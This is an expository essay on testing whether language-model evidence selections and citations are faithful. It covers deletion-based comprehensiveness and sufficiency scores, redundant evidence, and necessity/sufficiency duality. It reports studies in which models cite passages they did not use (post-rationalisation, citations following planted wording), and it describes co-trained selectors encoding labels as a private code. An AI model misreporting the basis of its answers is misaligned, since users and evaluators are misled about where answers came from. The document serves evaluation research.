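# Redundant evidence and the gap between sufficiency and necessity in testing evidence selections

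## Evidence selections and the two deletion tests that score them

A language model that answers questions from documents usually reads a handful of passages fetched by a search component, along with the question. The system returns the answer with pointers to the text behind it, such as bracketed citations in a chat assistant or highlighted sentences in a document viewer. An evidence selection is the set of passages that a system offers as the basis of its answer. In older work on text classifiers, an evidence selection is called a "rationale" and is often a set of words rather than whole passages.

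Any passage containing the relevant fact is enough for a reader who only wants to check that an answer is right, but a reader who wants to know which passages the model based its answer on needs to see those specific passages. To test whether a selection contains the passages the model used, researchers usually delete parts of the input. They remove the selected passages and see whether the model's confidence in its answer falls, then supply only the selected passages and see whether the confidence remains.

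### Selector and reader

A selector picks the passages, and a reader produces the answer from the text it receives. One model can fill both roles, and the order of the two steps greatly affects what can be learned from a selection.

In the strictest arrangement, the selector runs first and the reader receives only the text it selected. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, call the selector an encoder and the reader a decoder. They regard such models as inherently faithful because anyone can see which snippets the decoder received. A footnote adds that this assumes the encoder and decoder are independent. If a developer trains them together, the choice of words can itself become a signal for the answer. Even when the two are fully separate, the guarantee covers only what the reader received, and a reader that received three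 passages may have used only one.

Current systems still use this design. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) includes the prompt for a language-model selector that picks bundles of stored evidence for a "final answerer". The selector must cover every component of the question, but when several bundles fill the same component, it keeps only the most specific one, so the answerer never sees the duplicates.

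Other systems answer first and select evidence afterwards. In the document assistant of *PaperTrail* (2026), an answerer model reads the source papers and responds, and a separate extraction model then breaks the response into claims and looks for evidence for each. Nothing ensures that this evidence is what the answerer relied on. A third option is a single model that writes a statement followed immediately by the numbers of the sentences it cites. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve this format. The deletion tests are useful in these arrangements because the reader saw more text than the selection contains.

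### Faithful versus convincing

A selection is faithful if it names the evidence the model used, and plausible if it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept strictly apart, and that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful loses some information about the computation.

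A cited passage can easily support an answer without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a passage giving Berlin as the capital may have taken the answer from that passage. Or it may have known the answer from training and attached a passage that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases. They therefore define a citation as faithful if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on the statement. Most citation benchmarks check support, which doesn't test the causal condition.

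In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the input. The citation followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims across three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a web-based set. The planted words arguably make the episode summary weak evidence for the answer, and the model may really have read them, so the result is better evidence that citations follow surface wording than of where the answer came from.

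Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where an answer comes from. They replaced a value in every retrieved passage with a false one and re-ran the question. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify still had the original value, which must have come from training. The four of their six models with more than 1.5 billion parameters gave a citation for 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as for claims that came from the passages.

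### The two scores

The usual form of both deletion tests comes from ERASER. Here x is the full input, r is the selection, x∖r is the input with the selection removed, and j is the answer the model gave on the full input, right or wrong. The probability that the model m assigns to j on a given input is m(·)ⱼ.

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the selected text is deleted. A high score is good because it means the model relied on that text. A negative score means the answer became more probable without the supposed evidence, which is a reason to doubt the selection.

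Sufficiency also measures a fall in the predicted class's probability, this time when everything except the selection is deleted, so lower scores are better. Zero means the selection alone does as well as the whole input, and a negative score means it does better. The name is misleading, because a selection with a high ERASER sufficiency score does not suffice.

Several later papers reversed the score so that higher is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define sufficiency as 1 − max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ), so that 1 is perfect. They also rescale it against the model's behaviour on an empty input, because a classifier that answers "no personal attack" when it sees no text would otherwise make an empty selection look perfectly sufficient. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021), *Incorporating Attribution Importance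 for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) also use the reversed form. Chuang and colleagues reverse the sign too, but with log probabilities, and use the sum of their two scores as a reward for better citations. A sufficiency of 0.9 is therefore terrible under one formula and excellent under another, so anyone comparing tables has to check which formula each paper uses.

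### Averaging over cut-offs

The formulas require a definite selection, but many explanation methods only give each token (a word or piece of a word) an importance score, so someone has to decide how many of the top tokens to select. DeYoung and colleagues suggest taking as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, they also suggest taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, computing the drop at each level, and averaging the drops. They do this separately for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and call the result the "area over the perturbation curve".

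An averaged drop means little by itself, because deleting half of a document can hurt a model's performance whichever half is removed. So the benchmark also includes a baseline that orders tokens randomly, averaged over ten runs.

The movie-review results show how to read the numbers, though they come from a 2019 BERT-based classifier and don't indicate how today's systems would score. With tokens ordered by LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs, comprehensiveness was 0.187 and sufficiency 0.093. With random orderings, they were 0.058 and 0.330. LIME did better on both, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. The results also show that a more convincing ordering can be less faithful to the model. Ordering tokens by the model's attention weights matched the human-marked evidence better than LIME did (0.417 against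 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but did worse on both deletion scores, at 0.129 and 0.097. The sufficiency gap is tiny, so the evidence that attention is less faithful comes mostly from comprehensiveness.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still presents both scores as ways to evaluate faithfulness, but it notes that different faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in conflicting orders.

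### Enough evidence and all the evidence

ERASER also uses these two words, with slightly different meanings, for human rationales, the evidence that annotators mark. A human rationale is *sufficient* if it is enough to justify the judgement, and *comprehensive* if it includes all the evidence for that judgement. DeYoung and colleagues treat sufficiency as part of the definition of a rationale, but warn that many human rationales aren't comprehensive. For example, an annotator who has to justify calling a film review negative can stop after marking two damning sentences, even if the review has ten.

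For scoring a selector, that is a problem. Recall, the share of the real evidence that the selector found, comes out wrong if the reference list is incomplete, and a selector that picks a perfectly good unmarked sentence looks mistaken. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for extra annotations on parts of three datasets:

- For movie reviews, two fluent English speakers marked the 200 test documents.
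- For reports of clinical trials, four medical professionals marked 125 documents, at about half an hour each.
- For yes/no questions on Wikipedia articles, crowd workers marked 199 documents, three workers to a document.

The exhaustive annotations cover far more text than the ordinary ones. In the validation data for movie reviews, the ordinary annotations mark 7.45% of a document and the exhaustive ones mark 19.10%. For the clinical trials, the figures are 1.38% and 4.47%. These comparisons are rough because the document sets differ in size, but ordinary annotators seem to leave out more than half of the evidence in both cases.

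Carton and colleagues give an example of how this affects the scores. An annotator highlighted one personal attack in a Wikipedia comment and missed a second. Keeping only the highlighted words left the model's prediction intact, a perfect 1.0 on the reversed scale, but removing them lowered the prediction's probability by only 0.001.

### An invented example with five passages

A small made-up case has the same feature and is easier to take apart. Somebody asks in what year a plant opened, and the reader receives five passages:

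- **A:** the plant opened in 1974.
- **B:** the plant opened in 1974 (a separate document with the same fact).
- **C:** the plant closed in 1999.
- **D:** the plant ran for 25 years.
- **E:** a description of the town.

C and D together also yield the answer, by subtraction. Neither does so alone. The reader answers "1974", and its probability for that answer depends on which passages it gets:

| Passages in the input | Probability of "1974" |
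|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.96 |
| B, C, D, E (A removed) | 0.95 |
| A, B, C, D (E removed) | 0.96 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.93 |
| C and D, with or without E | 0.90 |
| C only | 0.15 |
| D only | 0.15 |
| D and E | 0.15 |
| E only | 0.10 |
| none | 0.10 |

The 0.10 with no passages is the reader's prior knowledge, what it can manage from training alone. The town description adds nothing to that.

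Suppose the selector selects passage A as its evidence. Comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01, and the sufficiency score is 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02. If it selects passage E instead, comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0.00 and the sufficiency score is 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86.

| Selection | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.86 |

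On Carton and colleagues' reversed scale, A's sufficiency would be 0.98 and E's 0.14. Rescaling against the empty input lowers E's score to exactly 0, which is about right for a passage irrelevant to the question, and leaves A's at about 0.98.

The sufficiency score clearly separates A from E. Comprehensiveness scores A, which contains the answer, only 0.01 higher than E, which describes the town, and rescaling hardly helps (A rises to 0.012). Jacovi and Goldberg trace such deletion tests to the assumption, which they describe but do not endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently to the model's reasoning. That assumption fails here because B still supplies the year when A is deleted.

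## Why repeated evidence makes the two scores disagree

Passage A in the plant example does well on sufficiency but scores only 0.01 on comprehensiveness, because B states the same year. Deleting more passages shows how much text has to go before the answer does:

| Passages deleted | Passages left | Probability of "1974" | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| A, B | C, D, E | 0.90 | 0.06 |
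| A, B, C | D, E | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| A, B, C, D | E | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Deleting both passages that state the year causes a drop of only 0.06, because the reader can still subtract 25 years from the closing date, 1999. If the closing date is deleted too, the reader can no longer work out the answer.

The 0.75 jump in the score when C is deleted depends on the order of deletion, so it doesn't show that C is the important passage. If D had been deleted before C, the jump would have come when D was deleted, since C alone also gives only 0.15. Deleting C first, with A and B still in place, would hardly have changed the score.

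More generally, if the input offers several separate routes to an answer, comprehensiveness stays near zero as long as deleting the selection leaves one route intact, and jumps when the deletion breaks them all. A selection that covers two routes out of three scores about as badly as one that covers none. Adding up the scores from separate deletions doesn't help either. If deleting A, B, C or D alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0.01, the four scores add up to 0.04, while deleting all four together gives 0.86.

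### Passing a passage the reader never used

The sufficiency score avoids this undercounting because it deletes the copies along with everything else. But it can give credit to the wrong passage.

Suppose the reader took "1974" from A and ignored B, but the selector selects B as the evidence. With only B in the input, the probability is 0.93, so the sufficiency score is 0.03 and B passes. C and D together score 0.06, which most people would also accept. Both selections are unfaithful because the reader used neither.

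The sufficiency test runs the reader on a new input, so it measures what the reader can do with B alone, not what it did with B when A was also there. Comprehensiveness doesn't catch the mistake of selecting B when the reader used A, because deleting B changes as little as deleting A. A faithful selection of A and an unfaithful selection of B therefore get nearly the same pair of scores. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that if two regions of a page state a fact, masking either or both can't reveal which one the model used.

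Larger selections can get even more undeserved credit. If the selector picks A, B, C and D, comprehensiveness is 0.86 and the sufficiency score is 0.00, although the reader used only A. Adding the town description E changes neither score. Both are still excellent, even though the selection is now the entire input and gives no information about which evidence the reader used. Anyone who uses these scores therefore also has to limit the size of the selection.

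### What each pair of scores can mean

Each combination of high and low scores has a standard interpretation, and each has at least one other:

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score | Usual interpretation | What else it may be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Sole evidence | A selection with every copy, or one that is most of the input | A, when A is the whole input: 0.84 and 0.00 |
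| Low | Low | Redundant evidence | An answer the reader already knew, or a copy it never used | A, with all five passages: 0.01 and 0.02 |
| High | High | One link of a chain | A link plus some irrelevant text | C, when the input is C, D and E: 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Low | High | Irrelevant text | One link of a chain that the reader doesn't need | E, with all five passages: 0.00 and 0.86 |

The chain example requires removing A and B. The reader gives "1974" a probability of 0.90 when it has C, D and E. Deleting C lowers that to 0.15, and so does keeping only C, because the reader needs both the closing date and the running time.

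When A and B are restored, C moves to the bottom row. Keeping only C still gives a bad sufficiency score, 0.81, but deleting C now has almost no effect. C is half of a valid derivation, yet its scores look much like those of the town description. It is therefore risky to call a passage irrelevant when it might need to be combined with another.

Prior knowledge can produce the same pair of low scores as redundancy. For example, a second reader might have learned the plant's history in training and answer "1974" with probability 0.95 on an empty input and 0.96 on any other input. Neither deleting A nor keeping only A would change this reader's probability of answering "1974". An evaluator who sees only the two scores might conclude that the documents contain copies of A, when the reader didn't need the documents.

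The two cases differ on other inputs. The town description also has a sufficiency score of 0.00 for the second reader, whereas it was 0.86 for the first. The empty input gives 0.95 for the second reader and 0.10 for the first. Carton and colleagues' rescaling against the empty input is of limited help here, because the gap between the empty and full inputs is 0.01 for the second reader, so the rescaled score depends on differences smaller than a hundredth.

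### Deleting citations one at a time

Some evaluators delete each cited passage separately and call the result comprehensiveness. When evidence is redundant, this can give a much lower score than deleting the whole selection. Deleting A, B, C and D together gives a score of 0.86, but deleting A alone gives 0.01, and deleting any one of the others while A remains scores no higher. A selection that lists every copy would therefore look worthless, even though the original test asks for exactly that.

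This matters for Cedar, a language-model pipeline that reads a child's diabetes record, predicts an outcome such as high blood pressure, and lists the record values behind its prediction. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested these citations by masking parts of the record and running the prediction again, using 70 type 2 diabetes records, with about 29 citations each, and 40 type 1 records. Keeping only the cited values barely changed the predictions. Mean sufficiency was 0.95 in both groups, on a reversed scale where 1 is perfect. Mean comprehensiveness was 0.08 for type 2 and 0.05 for type 1.

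Those last two figures are the fraction of cited values whose removal moved the prediction by at least 0.10, not falls in probability. Palacios and colleagues masked each value separately. They explain that Cedar cites tens of values per patient, so deleting all of them would remove most of the input and measure little. That's reasonable, but it also makes the 0.95 less impressive, since a selection that contains most of the input should reproduce the prediction almost automatically.

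They also masked the most important citations together. Masking the top citation moved the prediction by 0.11 on average, and masking the top ten moved it by 0.32. Masking ten randomly chosen values moved it by only 0.065. So the cited values matter as a group, even though few matter individually.

Palacios and colleagues attribute the gap between the scores to many clues that support one another. Redundancy is a plausible part of the explanation, since body-mass readings from successive visits carry much of the same information. But the scores would look similar if each value independently contributed a small amount to the prediction. Comparing the shift from masking a group with the sum of the shifts from masking each member separately could distinguish the two explanations. The joint shift would about equal the sum if the contributions were independent, and would be larger if the values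 were redundant.

### When the reader receives only the selection

So far the reader has had all five passages, but in a select-then-predict pipeline it receives only what the selector picked. DeYoung and colleagues regard such pipelines as inherently faithful, and in ERASER they report only the pipelines' agreement with human annotators, without either deletion score.

Leaving the scores out was sensible. Suppose the selector picks A and the reader answers "1974" with probability 0.94. To measure sufficiency, the evaluator gives the reader only the selection, which is what it had in the first place. The score is 0.00 by definition. (If the evaluator reruns the selector too, this holds only if the selector, offered A alone, picks A again.)

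Comprehensiveness depends on which components the evaluator reruns and what text they get:

| What the evaluator runs | What the reader receives | Probability of "1974" | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pipeline, without A in the documents | B | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| The reader alone, on all the remaining text | B, C, D, E | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| The reader alone, without A in its own input | nothing | 0.10 | 0.84 |

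In the first test, the selector picks B because A is gone. The answer stays the same, so comprehensiveness is near zero for A, even though A was the only passage the reader originally read. The result is correct for the pipeline, since withdrawing A wouldn't change its answer, but it doesn't follow that A had no part in producing the original answer.

The second test bypasses the selector and gives the reader text it would never receive in normal use. Here the probability even rises slightly, which would count against A under ERASER's interpretation. A reader trained on short selections may also behave strangely when given four passages at once, so a change in probability may have nothing to do with the evidence.

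Only the third test bears on what the reader did. The reader received only A, and without A the probability falls to 0.10, so the answer came from the passage rather than from training. If the selector passes on two copies, A and B, deleting both lowers the probability to 0.10, while deleting either one leaves it at 0.93 or 0.94. The pipeline still guarantees that the reader had no other text, but it can't show which copy the reader used.

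Agreement with human annotators can be low because a text contains more good evidence than the selector picks. One of ERASER's pipelines, built from two BERT models, scored 0.860 out of 1 at classifying film reviews but only 0.145 for overlap with the words that annotators marked. Some of the gap is probably because this pipeline selects whole sentences, while the annotators marked shorter spans.

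### Training a selector on the scores

A developer can also use these scores as training targets, so that the selector learns to make selections that score well. When the evidence is redundant, the selector would probably learn to collect every copy.

ERASER's version of comprehensiveness follows Yu and colleagues' *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). Their main worry was that a selector and a reader trained together can turn the choice of words into a private code. For example, the selector could pass on the first word of a text when the label is negative and the last word when it is positive. The reader would then predict the label perfectly from one word, but the selection would explain nothing, because all the real evidence would be in the text the selector left out.

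Yu and colleagues therefore added a third model, a "complement predictor", which learns to guess the label from the leftover words. They trained the selector to make this model fail while the reader still succeeded. A good selection has to meet three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the selection predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the leftover text leaves more uncertainty about the label than the selection does, by at least a margin h.
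- **Compactness:** the selection stays within a limit on its number of words and a limit on how often it starts and stops.

The compactness condition rules out selecting the whole text. To enforce comprehensiveness, they penalise the selector by

max(Lₚ − L_c + h, 0)

where Lₚ is the reader's prediction loss on the selection and L_c is the complement predictor's loss on the leftovers. Once L_c exceeds Lₚ by h, the penalty is zero and the selector gains nothing from it by taking more text.

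In the plant example, the loss on a single question is minus the logarithm of the probability of "1974". The gap L_c − Lₚ is therefore ln(probability on the selection) − ln(probability on the rest). (This treats the reader and the complement predictor as the same model, which they aren't in the real system.)

| Selection | L_c − Lₚ |
|---|---|
| A | −0.01 |
| A, B | at most 0.11 |
| A, B, C | about 1.85 |
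| A, B, C, D | 2.26 |

The second row allows that A and B together may make the reader certain, and the third assumes that A, B and C together give 0.95. With a margin of 1, the selector has to take both copies and one link of the chain, and with a margin of 2, all four passages. So this target pushes a selector to collect every copy, up to the margin and the word limit. If the limit allows only one passage, no selection meets all three conditions. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection scheme that meets all three is optimal for their training objective, but this result has little bearing on inputs with more copies than the limit allows.

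They tested the method on beer reviews, using small recurrent networks that are very different from today's reader models. When every selector could highlight 20% of the words, adding the complement predictor to an existing method raised recall, the share of human-marked evidence that was highlighted, from 79.98% to 85.16%.

Complement control still left much of the evidence unselected. In a harder version with selections of about eight words, a model that saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly 73.2% of the time, barely below the 74.6% without complement control. Accuracy was 51.3% when no words were left over. Complement control made a much larger difference for a selector that knew the predicted label in advance and could easily encode it, reducing accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%. This suggests that the method was better at preventing private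 codes than at gathering all the evidence, at least under such a tight word limit.

*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a similar adversarial method for explaining why a model labels a comment as a personal attack. Its stated aim was to ensure that "redundant predictive signal is not omitted from a model's explanations". A moderator who wants to see every attack in a comment would presumably want this too.

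Chuang and colleagues apply the idea to language models that cite sentences. In SelfCite's reward, the sum of the two deletion scores, the probability on the full document cancels:

reward = ln p(statement | cited sentences) − ln p(statement | all other sentences)

This reward is the same gap as in the table above, but with no margin beyond which widening the gap stops earning more. It is described as measuring whether citations are both necessary and sufficient. But when copies of the evidence are in both the cited and the uncited passages, both terms are high and the reward is close to zero. With all five passages in the input, correctly citing A alone earns −0.01, while citing A, B, C and D earns 2.26. If A were the only passage, citing it would earn 2.24.

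It is less clear whether training would ever find that larger selection. Adding B to A gains at most about 0.12, and the large gain comes only with the third passage. SelfCite first samples ten possible citations from the model for each statement, on average 4.8 of them distinct, and keeps the one with the highest reward. A small gain can decide that ranking (in one published example, the top citation scored 0.578 and the model's original citation 0.547), but SelfCite can choose the full set of copies only if the model has sampled it.

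Chuang and colleagues found that citations grew longer, and they took two precautions. They excluded candidates of more than 384 tokens unless the citation was a single sentence. Without that cap, the average citation grew from 93.4 to 121.9 tokens. When they trained the model to prefer the winning citations, they also added random nearby sentences to any losing citation that was shorter, so that the model couldn't learn that longer is better. Without this balancing, citations averaged 152.9 tokens instead of 105.7.

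The extra text in the model's citations seems to be mostly irrelevant sentences rather than copies. Without length balancing, precision fell from 82.3% to 62.9% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents. Precision is based on GPT-4o's judgement of whether the cited text supports the statement. A copy does support it, so a model that was collecting copies should have kept its precision high.

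The effect of removing the 384-token cap is less clear, because precision fell only from 81.0% to 79.3%, and some of the additional text may well have been copies. But when Chuang and colleagues tried each half of the reward separately with the cap in place, the comprehensiveness half, which rewards collecting copies, didn't lengthen citations any more than the sufficiency half (92.9 tokens against 93.4). They didn't count how many copies of each fact the model cited before and after training, which would be the direct test. For now, the case that these targets produce copy-collecting rests mainly on the arithmetic, since the experiments had length limits that would have limited this behavior.

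### Is a low score an error?

Comprehensiveness has a good defence, because it was always meant to test whether a selection includes all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues introduce it with the question "were all features needed to make a prediction selected?" A selection of A leaves out B, C and D, so 0.01 is a fair score for completeness. The complement predictor of Yu and colleagues also tests for leftover evidence, so finding some is not a flaw in the test.

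This defence seems right about what the score measures. But DeYoung and colleagues then wrongly take a low score to suggest that the selection didn't influence the prediction. A's score of 0.01 shows that the remaining passages can support the answer, not that the reader ignored A.

If comprehensiveness is defended as a measure of completeness, a high score isn't proof of faithfulness either. For a reader that used only A, the complete selection contains three passages that played no part in the answer, and a selector that maximises the score will include all of them.

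The better selection depends on how someone wants to use it. A company that wants to stop the system from revealing the plant's opening year has to find A, B and at least one of C and D. A historian who wants to know where this answer came from needs only A, and the longer list would mislead them.

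## What necessity and sufficiency mean formally

A set of passages is necessary if removing all of them together changes the answer, and sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything else is removed. The company that wants to keep the plant's opening year from leaking needs a necessary set, while someone who only wants to check the date needs a sufficient one. Both terms have several exact definitions, which give different results even in the small plant example. Passage A's necessity is 0.62 by one definition and zero by another. An evaluator therefore has to decide which claim to test before running any tests.

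### The plant example with yes/no answers

The logic is easiest to follow if each input either yields the answer or doesn't. Say that "1974" survives when its probability stays above one half. It then survives exactly when the input contains A, or B, or both C and D, with or without the town description E. (Any cut-off between 0.15 and 0.90 gives the same rule.)

The input has three minimal sufficient subsets: {A}, {B} and {C, D}. Breaking all three requires deleting A, B and either C or D, so the minimal necessary sets are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. No single passage or pair of passages is necessary.

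Either list can be worked out from the other if an input that yields "1974" always still yields it when a passage is added.

Under this assumption, a selection is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient subset. If it contains one, that subset yields the answer, and adding the rest of the selection can't change that. Conversely, we can reduce any sufficient selection to a minimal sufficient subset by removing one unneeded passage at a time until every remaining passage is needed for the answer.

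A selection is necessary exactly when it shares at least one passage with every minimal sufficient subset. If it shares no passage with one of these subsets, deleting the selection leaves that subset in the input, so the answer stays the same. Conversely, if the answer stays the same after the selection is deleted, the remaining passages are sufficient, so they contain a minimal sufficient subset that shares no passage with the selection.

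If an input has k minimal sufficient subsets and no two of them share a passage, every necessary set has at least k passages, because it must include at least one from each subset. Here k is 3, and {A, B, C} has exactly three passages. Whenever k is 2 or more, deleting any single passage will not change the answer. If ten unrelated documents all give the year, an evaluator has to delete at least ten passages to change the answer.

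The lower bound k can be smaller than the smallest necessary set. Suppose a reader accepts a claim when any two of three witness statements support it. The minimal sufficient subsets are the three pairs, and any two pairs share a statement, so k is 1. But deleting one statement leaves a pair intact, so a necessary set must contain at least two. A single passage is necessary only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient subset.

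### The hitting-set duality

A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is a "hitting set" of that collection. In the plant example, the minimal necessary sets, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, are the minimal hitting sets of the three routes, {A}, {B} and {C, D}. The three routes are also the minimal hitting sets of {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this relationship for machine-learning classifiers that can be expressed in formal logic. Their "abductive" explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Their "contrastive" explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they vary while the rest stay fixed. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the contrastive ones, and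 vice versa.

The proof uses Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. The statement "the input has these feature values, and the model predicts something else" is a contradiction, because the model makes its original prediction for those values. An abductive explanation is a minimal group of feature values that is enough to produce the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal group whose removal eliminates it. Logicians already knew that these two kinds of group are minimal hitting sets of each other, so the theorem for classifiers followed almost immediately.

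Chains and copies have their sufficient and necessary sets swapped. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example of a chain, in which the only minimal sufficient set contains features 2 and 3. Changing either feature can change the prediction, so testing one feature at a time finds both. With two copies, each is sufficient alone and only the pair is necessary. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) has a mixed case like the plant's, where the sufficient sets {1, 2} and {3} give the necessary sets {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

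The duality also lets us define a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set and no minimal necessary set. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) includes the result that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal necessary set. C belongs to one of each, although deleting it from the full set of five passages gave scores much like those for deleting the town description. E belongs to none, so it is irrelevant.

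All of this requires the complete list. An evaluator who has found only {A} and {B} would conclude that {A, B} is necessary, but that is wrong because C and D remain. Algorithms that search for the missing subsets exploit this kind of failure.

### When passages conflict

The proofs above fail if adding a passage can destroy support. For example, a different input contains passages A and B, which give 1974 as the year the plant opened, and a new passage F, which gives 1976. Suppose the reader follows the majority and gives no year when there is a tie. Given all three passages, it answers "1974".

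A alone yields "1974", and so does B alone, so each is a minimal sufficient subset. Each is also necessary by itself, because deleting it leaves the other tied with F and the answer is lost. This happens even though two separate minimal sufficient subsets suggest that a necessary set should need at least two passages. Comprehensiveness would be high for either passage, despite its copy in the input, because the reader needs both copies to outvote F.

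Real classifiers can behave like this. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) examined a neural network that labels film reviews. The network labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Either "choose" or "even" alone was enough for a negative label. Yet changing "choose" in the full sentence flipped the label, although "even" was still there. Taken at face value, these results mean that some of the other words counteract "even".

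Ignatiev and colleagues' theorem doesn't need a separate assumption about conflict, because their definition of sufficiency is stricter. The chosen feature values must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and fixing more features can't break that guarantee. The equivalent definition for passages calls a selection sufficient only if the answer stays the same whichever of the other passages are added. Under this definition A is not sufficient, because adding F gives a tie, but {A, B} is sufficient, because it gives the same answer with or without F.

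The definition of a necessary set also has to change. A set is now necessary if at least one deletion, of all its passages or only some of them, changes the answer. The duality then holds even when passages conflict. If a selection passes the stricter test, no deletion outside it changes the answer, so every necessary set must overlap it. If it fails, some larger input that contains it loses the answer, and the passages missing from that input form a necessary set that doesn't overlap the selection. In the conflict example, the only minimal sufficient subset is {A, B}, and the minimal necessary sets are {A} and {B}.

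The price is more runs of the reader: sixteen to test a single passage out of five, against two for ERASER's sufficiency score.

In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) call this stricter test "deletion sufficiency". They reserve "sufficiency" for the still stronger condition that *every* input containing the explanation gets the same label, including inputs with new material. This is often impossible. If "great" is a positive review and "not great" is a negative one, no piece of the first review can guarantee a positive label, since the second review contains all of it. They call an instance such as "great" a co-bound, and prove that every instance can have a sufficient explanation only if there are no co-bounds.

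Co-bounds occurred in nine of the ten datasets tested, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and film reviews. In the film-review set, 21% of instances were co-bounds, but that number is inflated because the set includes sentence fragments as separate items. In a set of enzymes, only 2.2% of instances were co-bounds, but removing them would mean relabelling 82% of the data because so many instances contain one another. The counts use the datasets' own labels, so they apply to any classifier that gets those labels right.

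For documents, the stronger standard is too strict. Someone can always add a correction saying the plant opened in 1976, and then even the original five passages together don't guarantee "1974". So a claim that an evidence selection is sufficient has to be limited to the passages the reader had.

Deletion sufficiency has the opposite weakness. Some selection always passes, since the whole input does, but a selection can pass without being informative. Weinbauer and colleagues give the example of a graph without cycles. Deleting parts of the graph never creates a cycle, so a single node counts as a deletion-sufficient explanation for why it has none. Likewise, if a reader can give the opening year from training alone, even the empty selection passes.

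### Probabilities over random deletions

A yes/no definition treats A and the pair C, D as equally good evidence, and it can't express how much of the support a selection covers. Watson and colleagues replace it with two probabilities, both of which depend on a distribution over possible inputs:

sufficiency of a factor = P(the answer survives | the factor is present)

necessity of a factor = P(the factor is present | the answer survives)

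A factor can be any property of the input, such as "contains A" or "contains both C and D". Sufficiency is analogous to a classifier's precision, and necessity to its recall.

If each passage in the plant example is kept with probability one half, independently of the others, all 32 possible inputs are equally likely. The answer is lost only when A and B are both missing and at least one of C and D is also missing. Three combinations of C and D meet that condition, each with or without E, so six inputs lose the answer and 26 keep it.

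A is in 16 inputs, and all 16 keep the answer. Its sufficiency is 16/16 = 1, and its necessity is 16/26, about 0.62. E is also in 16 inputs, of which 13 keep the answer. Its sufficiency is 13/16, about 0.81, and its necessity is 13/26 = 0.5.

E's scores are surprisingly good for a description of the town. Its sufficiency is high because most random inputs contain the year. Its necessity is one half because it is in half of all inputs, whatever the answer. Scores are meaningful only when compared with these baselines, and A beats both. Even then, necessity penalises evidence that comes in several parts. C and D together are enough to give the answer, but only eight inputs contain both, so their necessity is 8/26, about 0.31, which is lower than E's.

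The distribution matters a great deal. If p is the probability of keeping each passage, the answer survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)²(1 − p²), which gives:

| Chance of keeping each passage | A: sufficiency | A: necessity | E: sufficiency | E: necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

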